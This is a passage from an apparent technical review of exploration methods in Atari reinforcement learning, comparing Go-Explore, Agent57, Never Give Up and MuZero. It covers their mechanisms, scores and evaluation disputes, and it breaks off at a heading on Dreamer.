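| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

Training on the routes nearly doubled the score on Montezuma's Revenge and left Pitfall! almost unchanged. On Gravitar and Venture, the networks scored well below the routes they learned from. Salimans and Chen could not get an agent through a whole human recording of Gravitar or Pitfall!, so even these results improve on the original algorithm.

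Cells based on game knowledge raised the final networks' averages to over 1.7 million on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human world record of 1.2 million, and to 102,571 on Pitfall!, where the maximum is 112,000. These figures supersede the 666,474 and 59,494 that Ecoffet and colleagues reported in their 2019 preprint. Without game knowledge, the average on Montezuma's Revenge hardly changed from the preprint's 43,763.

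Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the hand-written knowledge does not account for most of Go-Explore's score. They cite another team that used the same description of cells in a count-based method, which gives the agent a bonus that shrinks as visits to a cell add up. That method scored 12,240 on Montezuma's Revenge, less than a hundredth of Go-Explore's average. The two systems came from different teams, so differences in computation or tuning may account for part of the gap.

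Ecoffet and colleagues' own experiment with a simulated robot arm is better controlled. The arm has to pick up an object and place it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and it earns a reward only when the object is on the right shelf. Go-Explore's exploration phase ran for 20 million frames and found a solution for every shelf. A count-based agent with identical cells ran for two billion frames, a hundred times as many, but never earned the reward or learned to grasp the object reliably. They attribute this failure to derailment, because a random movement of the gripper easily spoils a grasp that took many exact movements to set up. Go-Explore avoids this by reloading the moment of the grasp. After robustification, 198 of the 200 training runs produced a reliable policy.

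### The dispute over determinism

The 2018 announcement claimed that Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge. Alex Irpan, who blogs about reinforcement learning, published his objections the same day, before there was a full paper. He liked the idea of returning to a state before exploring from it and considered the use of game knowledge a minor matter, but he objected to the training setup and the test.

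The test was the easier of the two to fix. Lehman and colleagues started each game with a random number of idle steps, while the best earlier agent had played with sticky actions, so the comparison favoured Go-Explore. Irpan suggested retraining the networks with sticky actions and reporting the new results.

Irpan cared more about the training. Go-Explore's exploration phase returned to cells only by resetting the emulator, and robustification needed resets as well, while the agent it was compared with used none. Lehman and colleagues report that the search solved the first level 45 times faster by loading saved states than by replaying the actions that led to them. Irpan argued that Atari games are useful tests because researchers deliberately withhold some information and see whether a general method copes. A method that depends on exact resets may not carry over to problems without them.

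He also doubted that a solution found without randomness could always be made robust afterwards. His example is an archery game with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. Without wind, a search will settle on the tiny bullseye. If wind lets the archer hit the tiny one with 10% of shots and the wide one with 90%, the wide one is worth an average of 45 points a shot and the tiny one 10, but the recordings all show shots at the tiny one.

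Lehman and colleagues replied in two notes added to the announcement in December 2018. They wrote that they had not known of the shift to sticky actions, and they agreed that tests should include randomness. For training, they argued that many applications need only a reliable final product, and they saw no reason not to use a simulator without randomness when one is available. They accepted that some problems have no simulator and proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases. They also acknowledged that an earlier method still held the record when training included randomness too.

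They also supplied the missing scores, first for the existing networks and then for networks that they had retrained with sticky actions.

| Networks and test | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, game knowledge | Pitfall!, game knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks, idle starts | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Original networks, sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Retrained networks, sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |

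The networks trained with game knowledge lost about 85 percent of their score on Montezuma's Revenge when tested with sticky actions (second row), which confirms Irpan's suspicion that idle starts were a weak test. The recovery in the third row shows that much of the weakness came from the training conditions. By 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues used sticky actions in both robustification and testing, and they left agents that hadn't been tested this way out of their comparisons.

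The archery objection still partly holds. Ecoffet and colleagues state that the recorded routes are informative only if a close approximation to them still earns a high reward in the random version of the game, and the tiny bullseye violates that condition. The lower scores on Gravitar and Venture may be due to this problem, although a network that had learned those games less well would produce the same drop. Irpan also wanted to see a method that faced sticky actions throughout training and had no control over the starting state. Ecoffet's team later built one, in which a trained policy replaces the resets.

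### What the network had to learn

The two sides disagreed about what should count as a solution, but they agreed that a program had found Go-Explore's routes, in a game with resets and no randomness, before the network's training began. The network plays without the archive, the cells or the saved states. It is fairly small, receives the last four frames in colour, carries a memory from one step to the next, and outputs a probability for each action.

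Like Salimans and Chen's agent, this network had to respond well to each screen on or near the recorded routes. It also had to get back on course after a repeated action. Its sticky-action scores are good evidence that it learned to do both.

Some networks did much better than the routes they were trained on. In 2018 the search with game knowledge solved over nine levels of Montezuma's Revenge on average, and the networks trained on its routes solved 29 on average under idle starts. This need not reflect a general ability to find the way. The levels after the third are nearly identical to it, differing only in the timing of events and the score on the screen, so habits from the first three would work in many later levels. It is harder to explain how a network trained on a Pitfall! route worth 22,505 points reached 64,616 in its best game. Lehman and colleagues believe that it applied skills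 from the recording to new situations. Billions of frames of trial and error could also have taught it new stretches of the route, as happened with the extra diamonds that Salimans and Chen's agent collected.

In Pitfall!, the network had to tell apart rooms that look alike while seeing only the screen, whereas the archive had used the room number during the exploration phase. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues found longer Pitfall! routes hard to robustify and suggested that identical-looking rooms might call for different actions. The later average of 102,571 implies that the 2021 networks mostly overcame this, presumably by using their memory to keep track of where they were. Tracking position is a step towards planning a route, but a network that does so can still follow fixed habits at each point.

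It is unclear from the scores whether the network internally compares a few continuations before each jump or has stored a good response for every familiar screen. Its design doesn't rule out the comparison. All the game scores above come from the original rooms, with the ladders and keys in their usual places, where a network that compares continuations would be hard to tell from one that has stored its responses.

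## Go-Explore with a learned return policy

Policy-based Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues presented alongside the saved-state version in 2021, does not reload saved game states. It therefore addresses Irpan's objection that a method relying on reloading might not carry over to problems where reloading is impossible. Every training game begins at the opening screen with sticky actions switched on, and a neural network must play its way back to an archived cell before exploring from there. The same network also plays the final test, so there is no robustification phase.

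The network is a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which gives a probability for each action a from the current screen s and the goal g. It has the same design as the robustified Atari network, except that a description of the goal cell enters partway through. This description is a string of ones and zeros encoding the same hand-chosen features that define a cell in the saved-state variant with game knowledge. The cells here are coarser, at 18 by 18 pixels instead of 8 by 16, so the network has fewer destinations to learn.

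### Following an archived route

Each practice game runs as follows:

1. The program picks a cell from the archive, with a stronger preference for recent discoveries than the saved-state version has, and looks up the best known route to it.
2. It turns the route into a list of cells, counting a cell once however long the agent stayed there.
3. It gives the network the next cell on the list as its goal.
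4. When the agent reaches that cell, or any of the nine cells after it on the list, the program pays a reward of 1 and moves the goal to the cell after the one reached.
5. When the agent reaches the last cell, the program pays a reward of 3, and exploration begins.

The window of ten cells lets the agent depart from the recorded route. If its goal is the fifth cell and it jumps across a gap straight to the ninth, the program accepts the jump and sets the tenth cell as the next goal. The agent earns a reward of 1 for the jump, whereas visiting all five cells in turn would have earned 5, so the window allows shortcuts but gives no extra reward for them. The program updates the archive while the agent is returning as well as while it is exploring, so it stores any better route to a cell that the agent finds during the return.

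The program also rewards the agent for game points, which it clips to between −2 and 2. Most Atari rewards are larger than 2, so nearly every scoring event is worth 2. Collecting a jewel therefore earns more than completing a single step along the route.

The PPO learning algorithm trains the network on the sum of these rewards, with help from self-imitation learning. A few of the parallel copies of the game do not play freely but replay archived routes, and the network learns from the recorded actions through the loss

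−log π(a | s, g) × max(0, R − V(s, g))

Here R is the discounted reward that followed the recorded action, and V is the network's estimate of the discounted reward from that point. If R is greater than V, the loss makes the recorded action more likely. Otherwise the second factor is zero and the recording has no effect. Ecoffet and colleagues rank this loss among the most important additions to the method.

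The network can still get stuck, for example by pressing the same few buttons in front of an obstacle. The program keeps track of how many actions the archived route needed to get from one goal to the next. Once the agent has used more than that, the program divides the network's raw scores for the possible actions by

e = 1 + (0.01 × n)²

where n is the number of extra steps. Suppose the network's score for one action is 5 higher than for another, which makes it about 148 times as likely. After 100 extra steps e is 2, and the ratio falls to about 12. After 300 extra steps e is 10, and the two actions are nearly level. So the agent behaves almost normally while it is making progress and increasingly at random when it is not. This largely avoids derailment. If another 1,000 steps pass without success, the program ends the game.

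### Exploring from the destination

Once the agent has arrived, the program flips a fair coin. On one side the agent takes random actions, as in the saved-state version. On the other, the network keeps playing towards goals that the program chooses by three rules:

- With a probability of 10 percent, the goal is an adjacent cell that the archive does not contain.
- With a probability of 22.5 percent, it is any adjacent cell, known or not.
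- With a probability of 67.5 percent, it is a cell from the archive, chosen by the usual weights.

If the archive already contains every adjacent cell, the program uses only the other two rules, in the same proportion as before, at 25 and 75 percent. It sets a new goal when the agent reaches the current one or has spent 100 steps trying. During this stage the network receives the goal cell itself, without a route to it.

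The coin flip allows the network and random actions to be compared directly within the same training runs. On both games, the network found over four times as many new cells as random actions, and its advantage grew during training. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to skills that carry over, since a network that has learned to jump over one skull can jump over the next. Some of the directed search had therefore moved into the network, at least in the sense that its learned behavior made the sampling much better. The program still decided where to go, recorded what had worked, and chose the next starting point.

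### The scores

Ecoffet and colleagues report that, averaged over ten training runs, the policy-based agent scored 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall! after 10 billion. Both scores are well above the average human's but far below the more than 1.7 million and 102,571 achieved by using saved states and robustification with the same kind of game knowledge. The policy-based agent's scores were still rising when training stopped, so part of the gap may be due to training time.

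The result answers much of Irpan's complaint, since the agent faced randomness throughout and never chose its starting state. It is also relevant to his archery example, in which the bullseye is too small to hit in wind. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a robot has to cross a busy highway and there is an overpass some way off. A search with saved states can cross the highway a little at a time, saving after each lucky step, and this shorter route then replaces the safe one. A policy-based agent has to make the whole crossing again each time under different traffic, so it is unlikely to succeed that way and more likely to learn to use the overpass. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest recording how often the agent succeeds in reaching each cell, so that an unreliable route cannot replace a reliable one, but neither Atari game required this and they did not build it.

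On Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers ended each game at the first death because of a fault in the emulator. Losing a life costs no points, and the agent had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return faster to a room's entrance. It then often reached the treasure room on its last life, and the fault prevented it from advancing to the next level. Trial and error during training can explain these sacrifices without any foresight by the agent, as it can explain the extra diamonds that Salimans and Chen's agent collected.

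### Where the route was stored

Ecoffet and colleagues tried giving the network the distant goal cell directly and rewarding it for arriving, but it did not perform well. In the version that worked, the route comes from the archive, and the network's job is to get from one cell to another nearby, despite skulls, ropes and repeated actions.

They think the network probably failed because goal-conditioned policies falter when goals are far away. That describes how such policies usually perform but doesn't explain why. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant cell faces the original hard-exploration problem again, with the cell in place of the key. The network may therefore have failed because training gave it almost nothing to learn from, rather than because it couldn't plan a long route. Networks trained on some other games have learned to plan over many steps.

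How much of the route the trained network had to store in its weights depends on what input it received during testing. Ecoffet and colleagues loaded stored checkpoints after training, ran each 100 times, and reported the average score when the agent returned to the highest-scoring cell in the archive. The test therefore still used the archive, at least to choose the destination. They don't say explicitly whether the program also gave the network the cells along the way, but their description of the method implies that it did, since "returning" there means following the archived route from one cell to the next. The poor results with distant goals also suggest this, because an agent that received only the final cell would be unlikely to have averaged 97,728 points.

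If the program did feed in the route, the long-range plan was in the archive, outside the network's weights. The deployed system consisted of a network, a stored list of cells, and a rule for moving down the list. It looked up which cell had the highest score but did not otherwise compare routes during play. The agent that Aytar and colleagues trained on YouTube videos was similar and probably also needed its checkpoints during play, but its route came from a human rather than a program. By contrast, the robustified Go-Explore network receives no goals and has to produce the whole journey from the screen and its own memory.

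If the network received only the final cell, its route through the many rooms along the way must have come from its weights, either as behavior learned for that destination or as something the network computed as it went.

Even on the likelier reading, the weights may store some of the route. Self-imitation trained the network on the recorded actions, so it could have learned what to do in each room of the best route without relying much on its goals. Two experiments on the trained network would help test this. One is to withhold the intermediate goals and see how far the agent gets. The other is to give it familiar cells as goals, in an order that no archived route contains. A network with a general short-range skill should follow the new order, while one that has memorized the old route should return to it.

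### Agents that work the same way

Guo and colleagues published a very similar agent in 2019, called DTSIL (diverse trajectory-conditioned self-imitation learning). It also keeps an archive of cells, returns to one with a trained policy and then explores. Ecoffet and colleagues say that the two teams arrived at the shared ideas independently, and they describe how the agents differ. DTSIL's network takes a stretch of the route as input, while theirs takes only the next cell. DTSIL's network was meant to receive the entire route, but most routes were too long, so the program feeds them in small pieces. DTSIL explores only with random actions. Late in training it also switches from promising cells to the highest-scoring ones, and its final score counts only the highest-scoring routes.

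At 3.2 billion frames, when DTSIL's training ended, policy-based Go-Explore led by roughly 18,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 on Pitfall!. It also played with sticky actions, while DTSIL did not. Go-Explore's own team reported these figures, and the two agents used slightly different cells on Pitfall!. The agents' designs matter more than their scores for the question of where planning happens. DTSIL's network receives the next part of the route as an input, so we have even less reason to think it plans the route itself.

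Both agents depend on cells that people designed. *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (Gallouédec and Dellandréa, 2022) replaced them with a learned representation. As the agent explores, a second network learns to compress each observation into a short code. For Atari, it learns to do this by rebuilding the screen from the code. The agent uses the distance between two codes as a measure of how different two places are.

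The program estimates how crowded each region of codes is and ranks the states it has visited from least to most crowded. It picks the state of rank R as its next destination with probability (1 − p)^(R−1) × p. If p is 0.1, the least crowded state has a 10 percent chance, the second 9 percent and the third 8.1 percent. Only the ranking affects the choice, so errors in the estimates do little harm as long as the order is about right.

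The intermediate goals still come from a recording of the states that led the agent to the destination earlier. The program drops any goal whose code is too close to the previous one's, which lets the agent take shortcuts. Replacing hand-made cells therefore changes how the system recognizes places, but the long-range route still comes from its store of past play, outside the network.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa also stopped using the best route found so far to a place, because it may be hard to repeat. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the quickest way to the foot of the left ladder is to jump from a ledge, which kills the explorer and ends the game. The longer way, by the right ladder, keeps him alive. They expect an agent that always follows the shortest route to miss the first key. Policy-based Go-Explore, whose games also ended at the first death, still collected far more than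 one key, but its routes could have the same weakness elsewhere.

They report that, without any game reward, their agent explored more than Go-Explore in a maze, with a simulated robot arm, and on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! The comparison measures how much of each environment an agent reached, not how well it would play for points. They used a different kind of learned encoding for each type of environment, choosing whichever worked best, so some human tuning remains.

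## Agent57 and its choice among exploration policies

Go-Explore directs its search with a list of the places it has reached. Agent57, built by the AI company DeepMind, has no such list and never reloads a saved state. Its training process gives a neural network an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, and before each game a small program sets how much that reward counts relative to points. Badia, Piot and colleagues reported in *Agent57* (2020) that a single agent trained this way beat the average human on all 57 games of a standard Atari collection.

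Most of Agent57's design comes from Never Give Up, an agent that Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues had introduced shortly before in *Never Give Up* (2020). All seven members of the Agent57 team had worked on it. Both agents build on R2D2, a descendant of DQN that adds a memory of earlier screens and learns from 256 copies of the game at once.

### Two kinds of novelty

Like Go-Explore, Never Give Up is designed to prevent detachment, which happens when an agent's novelty bonus for a half-explored area runs out. To do this, Badia and colleagues measure novelty both within the current game and over all of training, then multiply the two results.

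The measure within a game uses an episodic memory, which starts each game empty. At every step the program turns the screen into a short code, compares it with the ten most similar codes in the memory, and then stores it. The bonus is

r_episodic = 1 / (√(sum of similarities) + 0.001)

Each similarity lies between 0 and 1. If the memory already holds four near-identical codes, the sum is close to 4 and the bonus is about one half. A screen unlike anything earlier in the game has a sum close to 0 and gets a much larger bonus.

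The codes come from a network trained to predict, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent took between them. Details the agent can't influence don't help with that prediction, so they tend to drop out of the code. Without this filter, an agent on a busy street could collect bonuses by standing still while new pedestrians walk past.

Agent57 measures novelty over the whole of training with random network distillation, introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). One network has random weights that never change, and another learns to predict the first one's output for each screen the agent meets. Prediction errors are large on unfamiliar screens and shrink as similar screens recur. Burda and colleagues used the error as the exploration bonus, and to their knowledge theirs was the first method to beat the average human on Montezuma's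 Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The bonus is only a rough gauge of novelty. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that it does not count visits and does not shrink at a well-defined rate.

Never Give Up converts the error into a factor α, which is 1 for an average error and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above the average. The intrinsic reward is then

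r_intrinsic = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

If a screen has an episodic bonus of 0.5 and α is 3, the agent receives a reward of 1.5. If α is 9, the cap of 5 limits the reward to 2.5. If the screen has become familiar and α has fallen to 0.2, the agent still receives 0.5. Familiarity over years of play can therefore remove the increase but never the episodic bonus, which the agent can earn again in the next game.

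### Thirty-two policies in one network

The network learns from the game score plus β times the intrinsic reward. Because this bonus never disappears, a single value of β would permanently distract the agent from the score. Training therefore uses 32 values of β at once, from 0 (score only) to 0.3. The formula in the *Never Give Up* appendix puts 12 of the 32 below a tenth of the maximum and 13 above nine tenths, so most of the policies are close to one extreme or the other.

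Each β has its own discount factor, which sets how much a delayed reward counts. In Agent57 this ranges from 0.9999 for the policy trained on points alone to 0.99 for the most novelty-seeking one. Rewards therefore keep much of their value for around 10,000 steps (11 minutes of play) under the first policy and around 100 steps (seven seconds) under the second. The first policy needs the longer horizon because points are rare, while novelty bonuses arrive all the time.

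All 32 policies share the same weights, and the network receives the policy's number as an input. Badia and colleagues hoped that training the shared weights to seek novelty would also train them to get around a game, a skill the points-only policy could then exploit. Results on Pitfall! support this idea. R2D2 with the same learning rule but no novelty bonus never scored above zero there, while Never Give Up explored 46 rooms in an average game, crossed 14 of them before its first reward, and averaged about 8,400 points with its points-only policy. The policies seem to benefit from each other more through the shared weights than through shared experience. By default each policy learned only from its own games, and when half of the training data came from the other policies, the average score on the hard-exploration games fell slightly.

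Sharing weights also causes trouble when the two aims conflict. The Agent57 team shows this with an empty room containing one coin, where touching the coin earns a point and ends the game. The points-only policy should walk straight to the coin, and the novelty-seeking one should avoid it and visit every other square. With large values of β, Never Give Up's single network struggled to learn the walk to the coin. Agent57 therefore uses two networks, one estimating future points and one estimating future novelty, and adds them:

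Q = Q_points + β × Q_novelty

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, also says the split can help in games where novelty is a poor predictor of score.

### The meta-controller

Never Give Up gave every policy an equal share of the practice games. Agent57 instead uses a meta-controller, a program that treats the choice of policy as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide his coins between trying machines and playing the best one so far. In Agent57, each policy is a machine, and the score of one whole game is its payout.

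Each of the 256 parallel players has its own meta-controller, which works as follows:

1. It tries every policy once.
2. After that, before each new game, it picks a policy at random with a probability of one half.
3. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of m + 1/√n, where n is the number of recent games that the policy has played and m is its average score in them.
4. The player follows the chosen policy until the game ends.
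5. The meta-controller records the game's total score, without discounting and without any novelty bonus, and drops the oldest result.

"Recent" means the last 160 games according to the paper's main text, but the last 90 according to its table of settings. The window matters because the policies keep changing. A policy that used to score nothing may now play well, and an average over all its games would hide the improvement.

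Suppose there are three policies, called Points, Mixed and Novelty after what they train for, and the window holds six games. The table shows an invented run on a game with small scores. The middle columns give m + 1/√n for each policy before each game starts.

| Game | Points | Mixed | Novelty | Policy played | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | Points (first trial) | 0 |
| 2 | – | – | – | Mixed (first trial) | 1 |
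| 3 | – | – | – | Novelty (first trial) | 3 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | Novelty | 1 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 | Novelty | 2 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.58 | Points (random pick) | 5 |
| 7 | 3.21 | 2.00 | 2.58 | Points | 6 |
| 8 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 2.58 | Points | |

Before game 5, for example, Novelty has scored 3 and 1, so its value is 2 + 1/√2, or 2.71. By game 6, training has improved the shared weights, and a random pick shows that Points now plays well. Before game 8, the zero that Points scored in game 1 has left the window, so its value is 5.5 + 0.71 = 6.21. Counting all its games would have given 3.67 + 0.58 = 4.24 (rounded).

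The term 1/√n favours policies with few recent games, but it never exceeds 1. So in a game with scores in the thousands it hardly affects the choice, and the agent tries out other policies almost entirely through random picks.

### A search among 32 candidates

The meta-controller tries to maximize the score of a complete game by searching among 32 settings that the researchers fixed in advance. After seven games in the example, its record contains only six policy names and six scores. The record has nothing about rooms, keys or ladders, so the meta-controller cannot prefer one route to another or send the agent back to a promising ledge.

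Go-Explore's program chooses among places with stored routes, but no component of Agent57 stores routes. Reinforcement learning found Agent57's routes over tens of billions of frames by gradually shifting the weights towards actions that had led to novelty or points. The meta-controller only influenced which kind of experience the agent learned from.

The meta-controller cannot find a first reward either. Until some policy picks up the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, every policy's average is zero, and the formula selects whichever policy has played least. The novelty bonus has to guide exploration until then. An experiment in the *Agent57* paper supports this. Badia and colleagues added a meta-controller to R2D2 without a novelty bonus, so it chose only among discount factors. That agent beat the average human on 54 of 57 games. The three exceptions were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and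 Private Eye, all standard hard-exploration games.

### The scores

Agent57 passed the average human on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames. The last game on which it did so was Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. Skiing gives its reward only at the end, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the learning algorithm has to connect the final result with a mistake made near the top of the slope. Agent57 scored −4,203, against −4,337 for the average human and −3,272 for a perfect run.

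The appendix to *Agent57* shows how the parts contributed on the two best-known exploration games.

| Agent | Games above average human | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (no novelty bonus) | 52 | 2,300 | about 0 |
| R2D2 with meta-controller | 54 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 19,094 | 15,334 |
| Never Give Up with two networks | not reported | 11,540 | 15,195 |
| Never Give Up with meta-controller | not reported | 7,620 | 2,980 |
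| Agent57 | 57 | 9,352 | 18,756 |
| Average human | | 4,753 | 6,464 |

The novelty bonus accounts for the jump in scores on both games. The meta-controller helped the agent do well on a wider range of games, but there is no sign that it helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where Agent57 scored about half as much as Never Give Up, the agent it improves on. That ranking is uncertain, though, because the spread across Never Give Up's runs was 12,628 points, and the original *Never Give Up* paper reports a score of only about 10,400 on this game. MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, scored 0 on both games.

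The test conditions were also mild. Badia and colleagues left sticky actions off and relied for randomness on up to 30 idle steps at the start of each game and an occasional random action by the agent. They reported each agent's highest average score at any point in training. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature* that Agent57 reached the same milestone as Go-Explore, but "under easier, mostly deterministic conditions". They tested their own networks with both idle starts and sticky actions. Go-Explore's first networks had scored far lower with sticky actions than with idle starts, so Agent57's results don't show how well it would recover from a delayed jump.

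### What still runs during a scored game

The published scores come from an evaluator, a copy of the agent whose games never enter the training data. It has its own meta-controller, which has a window of 3,600 games and picks a policy at random only 1 percent of the time. For five games, the meta-controller chooses policies and learns from the results. For the next five, the evaluator plays the policy with the best average, and only those games count towards the score. The search among policies therefore pauses during scored games, but the evaluator still uses its result, a number stored outside the network's weights that sets which policy the network plays.

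The best policy was often not the one trained on points alone. On Skiing, the evaluator soon settled on a very long horizon. On Gravitar, Beam Rider and two others, Agent57 started with novelty-seeking policies and moved towards points-seeking ones as training went on. On Hero, the evaluator generally chose a high β and a short horizon throughout training, so a strong preference for novelty still shaped the agent's play during evaluation.

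The evaluator also has to keep measuring novelty. According to both papers' appendices, the network receives six inputs at each step: the screen, the previous action, the previous game reward, the previous intrinsic reward, the policy's number, and its own memory of the game so far. Badia and colleagues included the intrinsic reward because it depends on everything the agent has seen in the current game, and might otherwise seem arbitrary given the network's other inputs. The episodic memory, the network that produces its codes and the two networks of random network distillation therefore all run during scored games. This is true even for Never Give Up, whose published scores come from the policy with β = 0, which is not rewarded for novelty but still receives the intrinsic reward as an input.

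Agent57 therefore uses more components at runtime than Go-Explore's robustified network, but none of them contains a plan. Policy-based Go-Explore probably gives its network the next cell on a known route, while Agent57's network receives a single number measuring how unfamiliar the last screen was. Agent57's network can't look up where it has been or how it got there.

### Novelty-seeking inside and outside the weights

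These facts may mean that the network learned its novelty-seeking behaviour and now holds it in its weights. The best evidence is a test called Random Disco Maze in the *Never Give Up* paper. Each game takes place in a new 21-by-21 maze whose walls change colour at every step, and touching a wall ends the game. The agent receives no points, only the intrinsic reward. Badia and colleagues report that the trained agent explored any maze of this kind in a pattern resembling depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before backing up to try another. It often had to retrace a few dozen steps to reach an unexplored branch. A version with an untrained code network moved back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours made each visit look new.

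The network must have learned that retracing its steps leads to bonuses later. It couldn't have relied on stored routes, because the mazes were new, or simply reacted to the last bonus, because the way back to an unexplored branch passes through dozens of familiar squares that give little bonus. Ordinary value learning can teach an agent to retrace its steps, because with a discount factor of 0.99 a bonus 30 steps away keeps about three quarters of its value. The agent searches the maze by moving through it during play. It may or may not also compare possible paths internally before it moves.

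On the other reading, the machinery outside the network matters more, because it supplies both the novelty signal and the choice of policy. The same weights produce different play when only the policy's number changes. In Never Give Up, switching from the points-only policy (β = 0) to a novelty-seeking one (β = 0.3) lowered the average Pong score from 19.6, close to a perfect 21, to −9.7, and the Pitfall! score from about 7,800 to 1,300. The same switch raised the Montezuma's Revenge score from about 10,400 to 16,800. Badia and colleagues explain that reaching the second level takes many moves that earn no immediate points, and that the points-only policy had not fully picked up what the novelty-seeking one had learned.

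The episodic memory can also guide how the agent plays. In one experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, Badia and colleagues replaced the learned codes with the player's exact position, room, level and number of keys, and emptied the memory only after every third game. Each level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door earns 300 points but uses up a key. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors, which means passing up easy points earlier. The trained agent used a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three games. Its average score rose from 14,660 points in the first game to 34,040 in the third, in which it consistently reached the second level.

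Training gave this agent the ability to vary its play, while its memory recorded which combinations it had already tried. The network probably received this information through the intrinsic reward, which drops when the agent repeats itself. Together, the network and the memory worked through alternatives much as a search program does, although the objective was to avoid repetition and the higher score was a by-product. The result depends on the hand-made descriptions, since with learned codes the agent did not vary which keys and doors it used. Agent57 uses learned codes and empties its memory before every game, so it can't carry over a record of this kind.

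Both readings hold in part for Agent57. The skills and the tendency to head for unfamiliar places are in the weights, but a separate program sets the strength of that tendency, and others measure what counts as unfamiliar. It is less clear how much the network depends on that measurement, because it has its own memory of earlier screens and might be able to recognize familiar places without help. The experiments that removed a component, such as random network distillation, trained a new agent without it, so they don't show what an already trained network would do. A more direct test would freeze Agent57's weights, fix the policy's number, and replace the intrinsic reward with a constant during play. If the agent still sought out new rooms, its exploration would not depend entirely on an outside signal. That result would also bear on whether novelty had become an objective of the network's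 own.

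## MuZero and Dreamer, which plan with a learned model

Unlike Agent57, MuZero and Dreamer each learn a world model, one or more neural networks that predict the consequences of actions, and plan with it. Researchers distinguish two ways of planning with such a model. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model during play to choose its next action. In background planning, the training process uses the model to improve a policy, which then plays. MuZero does both and Dreamer does only the second, so comparing them helps to distinguish planning during play from planning during training.

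### MuZero's tree search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, a program that played board games by searching through future positions. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the game rules that AlphaZero was given.

Before each decision in an Atari game, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures:

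1. One network turns the last 32 frames and actions into a hidden state, a list of numbers that forms the root of the tree.
2. The search moves down the tree, at each point taking the action with the highest value of Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average return the search has found for that action so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all actions at that point.
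3. When the search reaches an action it has not tried, a second network predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third network then supplies action probabilities for the new state and estimates its value, meaning the points still to come.
4. The search adds the predicted rewards and the final value to the averages of every action on the path, then starts again from the root.

After 50 rounds, MuZero picks an action at random, favouring those the search tried most often, and repeats it for four frames. Each round adds one state to the search tree, so the tree can extend at most 50 decisions, or a little over three seconds, ahead. For anything later, MuZero relies on its value estimates.

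The same search also supplies training targets. MuZero trains its policy network to match the share of search visits that each action received, and its value estimates to match the points scored over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. It trains its reward predictions to match the rewards that the game gave. MuZero does not have to predict the screen, so its hidden state needs to contain only what helps with these three predictions.

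After 20 billion frames, MuZero outscored R2D2, the previous best agent, on 42 of the 57 Atari games. Its median score was 2,041 percent on a scale where random play is 0 and the average human is 100.

### Why lookahead cannot find the first reward

Badia and colleagues calculate that MuZero's 5th-percentile human-normalized score was only 0.03 percent, so it did no better than random play on roughly three of the 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0. MuZero also scored 0 on Pitfall!, but that counts as 3.4 percent because random play loses 229 points there.

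MuZero's search could not help the agent reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. Every reward the agent observes before picking up the key is zero, so training pushes the reward predictions towards zero. The value estimates also move towards zero, since they depend on observed rewards and on the search's own results. As a result, the search rates a branch that leads to the key no higher than one that ends in a pit.

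When Q is the same for every action, only the second part of the formula affects the search. If the policy network gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the search will try them about 25, 15 and 10 times in 50 rounds. Those shares become the policy's next training target, so the network learns about the same probabilities it already gives. The agent may still touch the key by accident, but the search doesn't make that more likely.

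On Pitfall!, lookahead can help the agent avoid the early penalties, and a score of exactly 0 suggests that it did. But lookahead cannot guide the agent to a treasure it has never collected.

The UCT planner failed on Montezuma's Revenge for a different reason. Its search never reached the key, but if it had, the emulator would have returned the reward. MuZero's model would predict no reward even if the search simulated the explorer picking up the key.

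When Dreamer's reward predictor started with random weights, it sometimes predicted large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning. Dreamer therefore sets the predictor's output weights to zero at the start. With either set of initial weights, the untrained model's predictions contain no information about where the real reward is.

This problem comes from the search's objective, so adding a novelty bonus might solve it. If the model also predicted that bonus, the same tree search could steer the agent toward unfamiliar rooms. Badia and colleagues list planning among the possible improvements to Agent57, which already has a novelty bonus.

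### Dreamer's imagined practice

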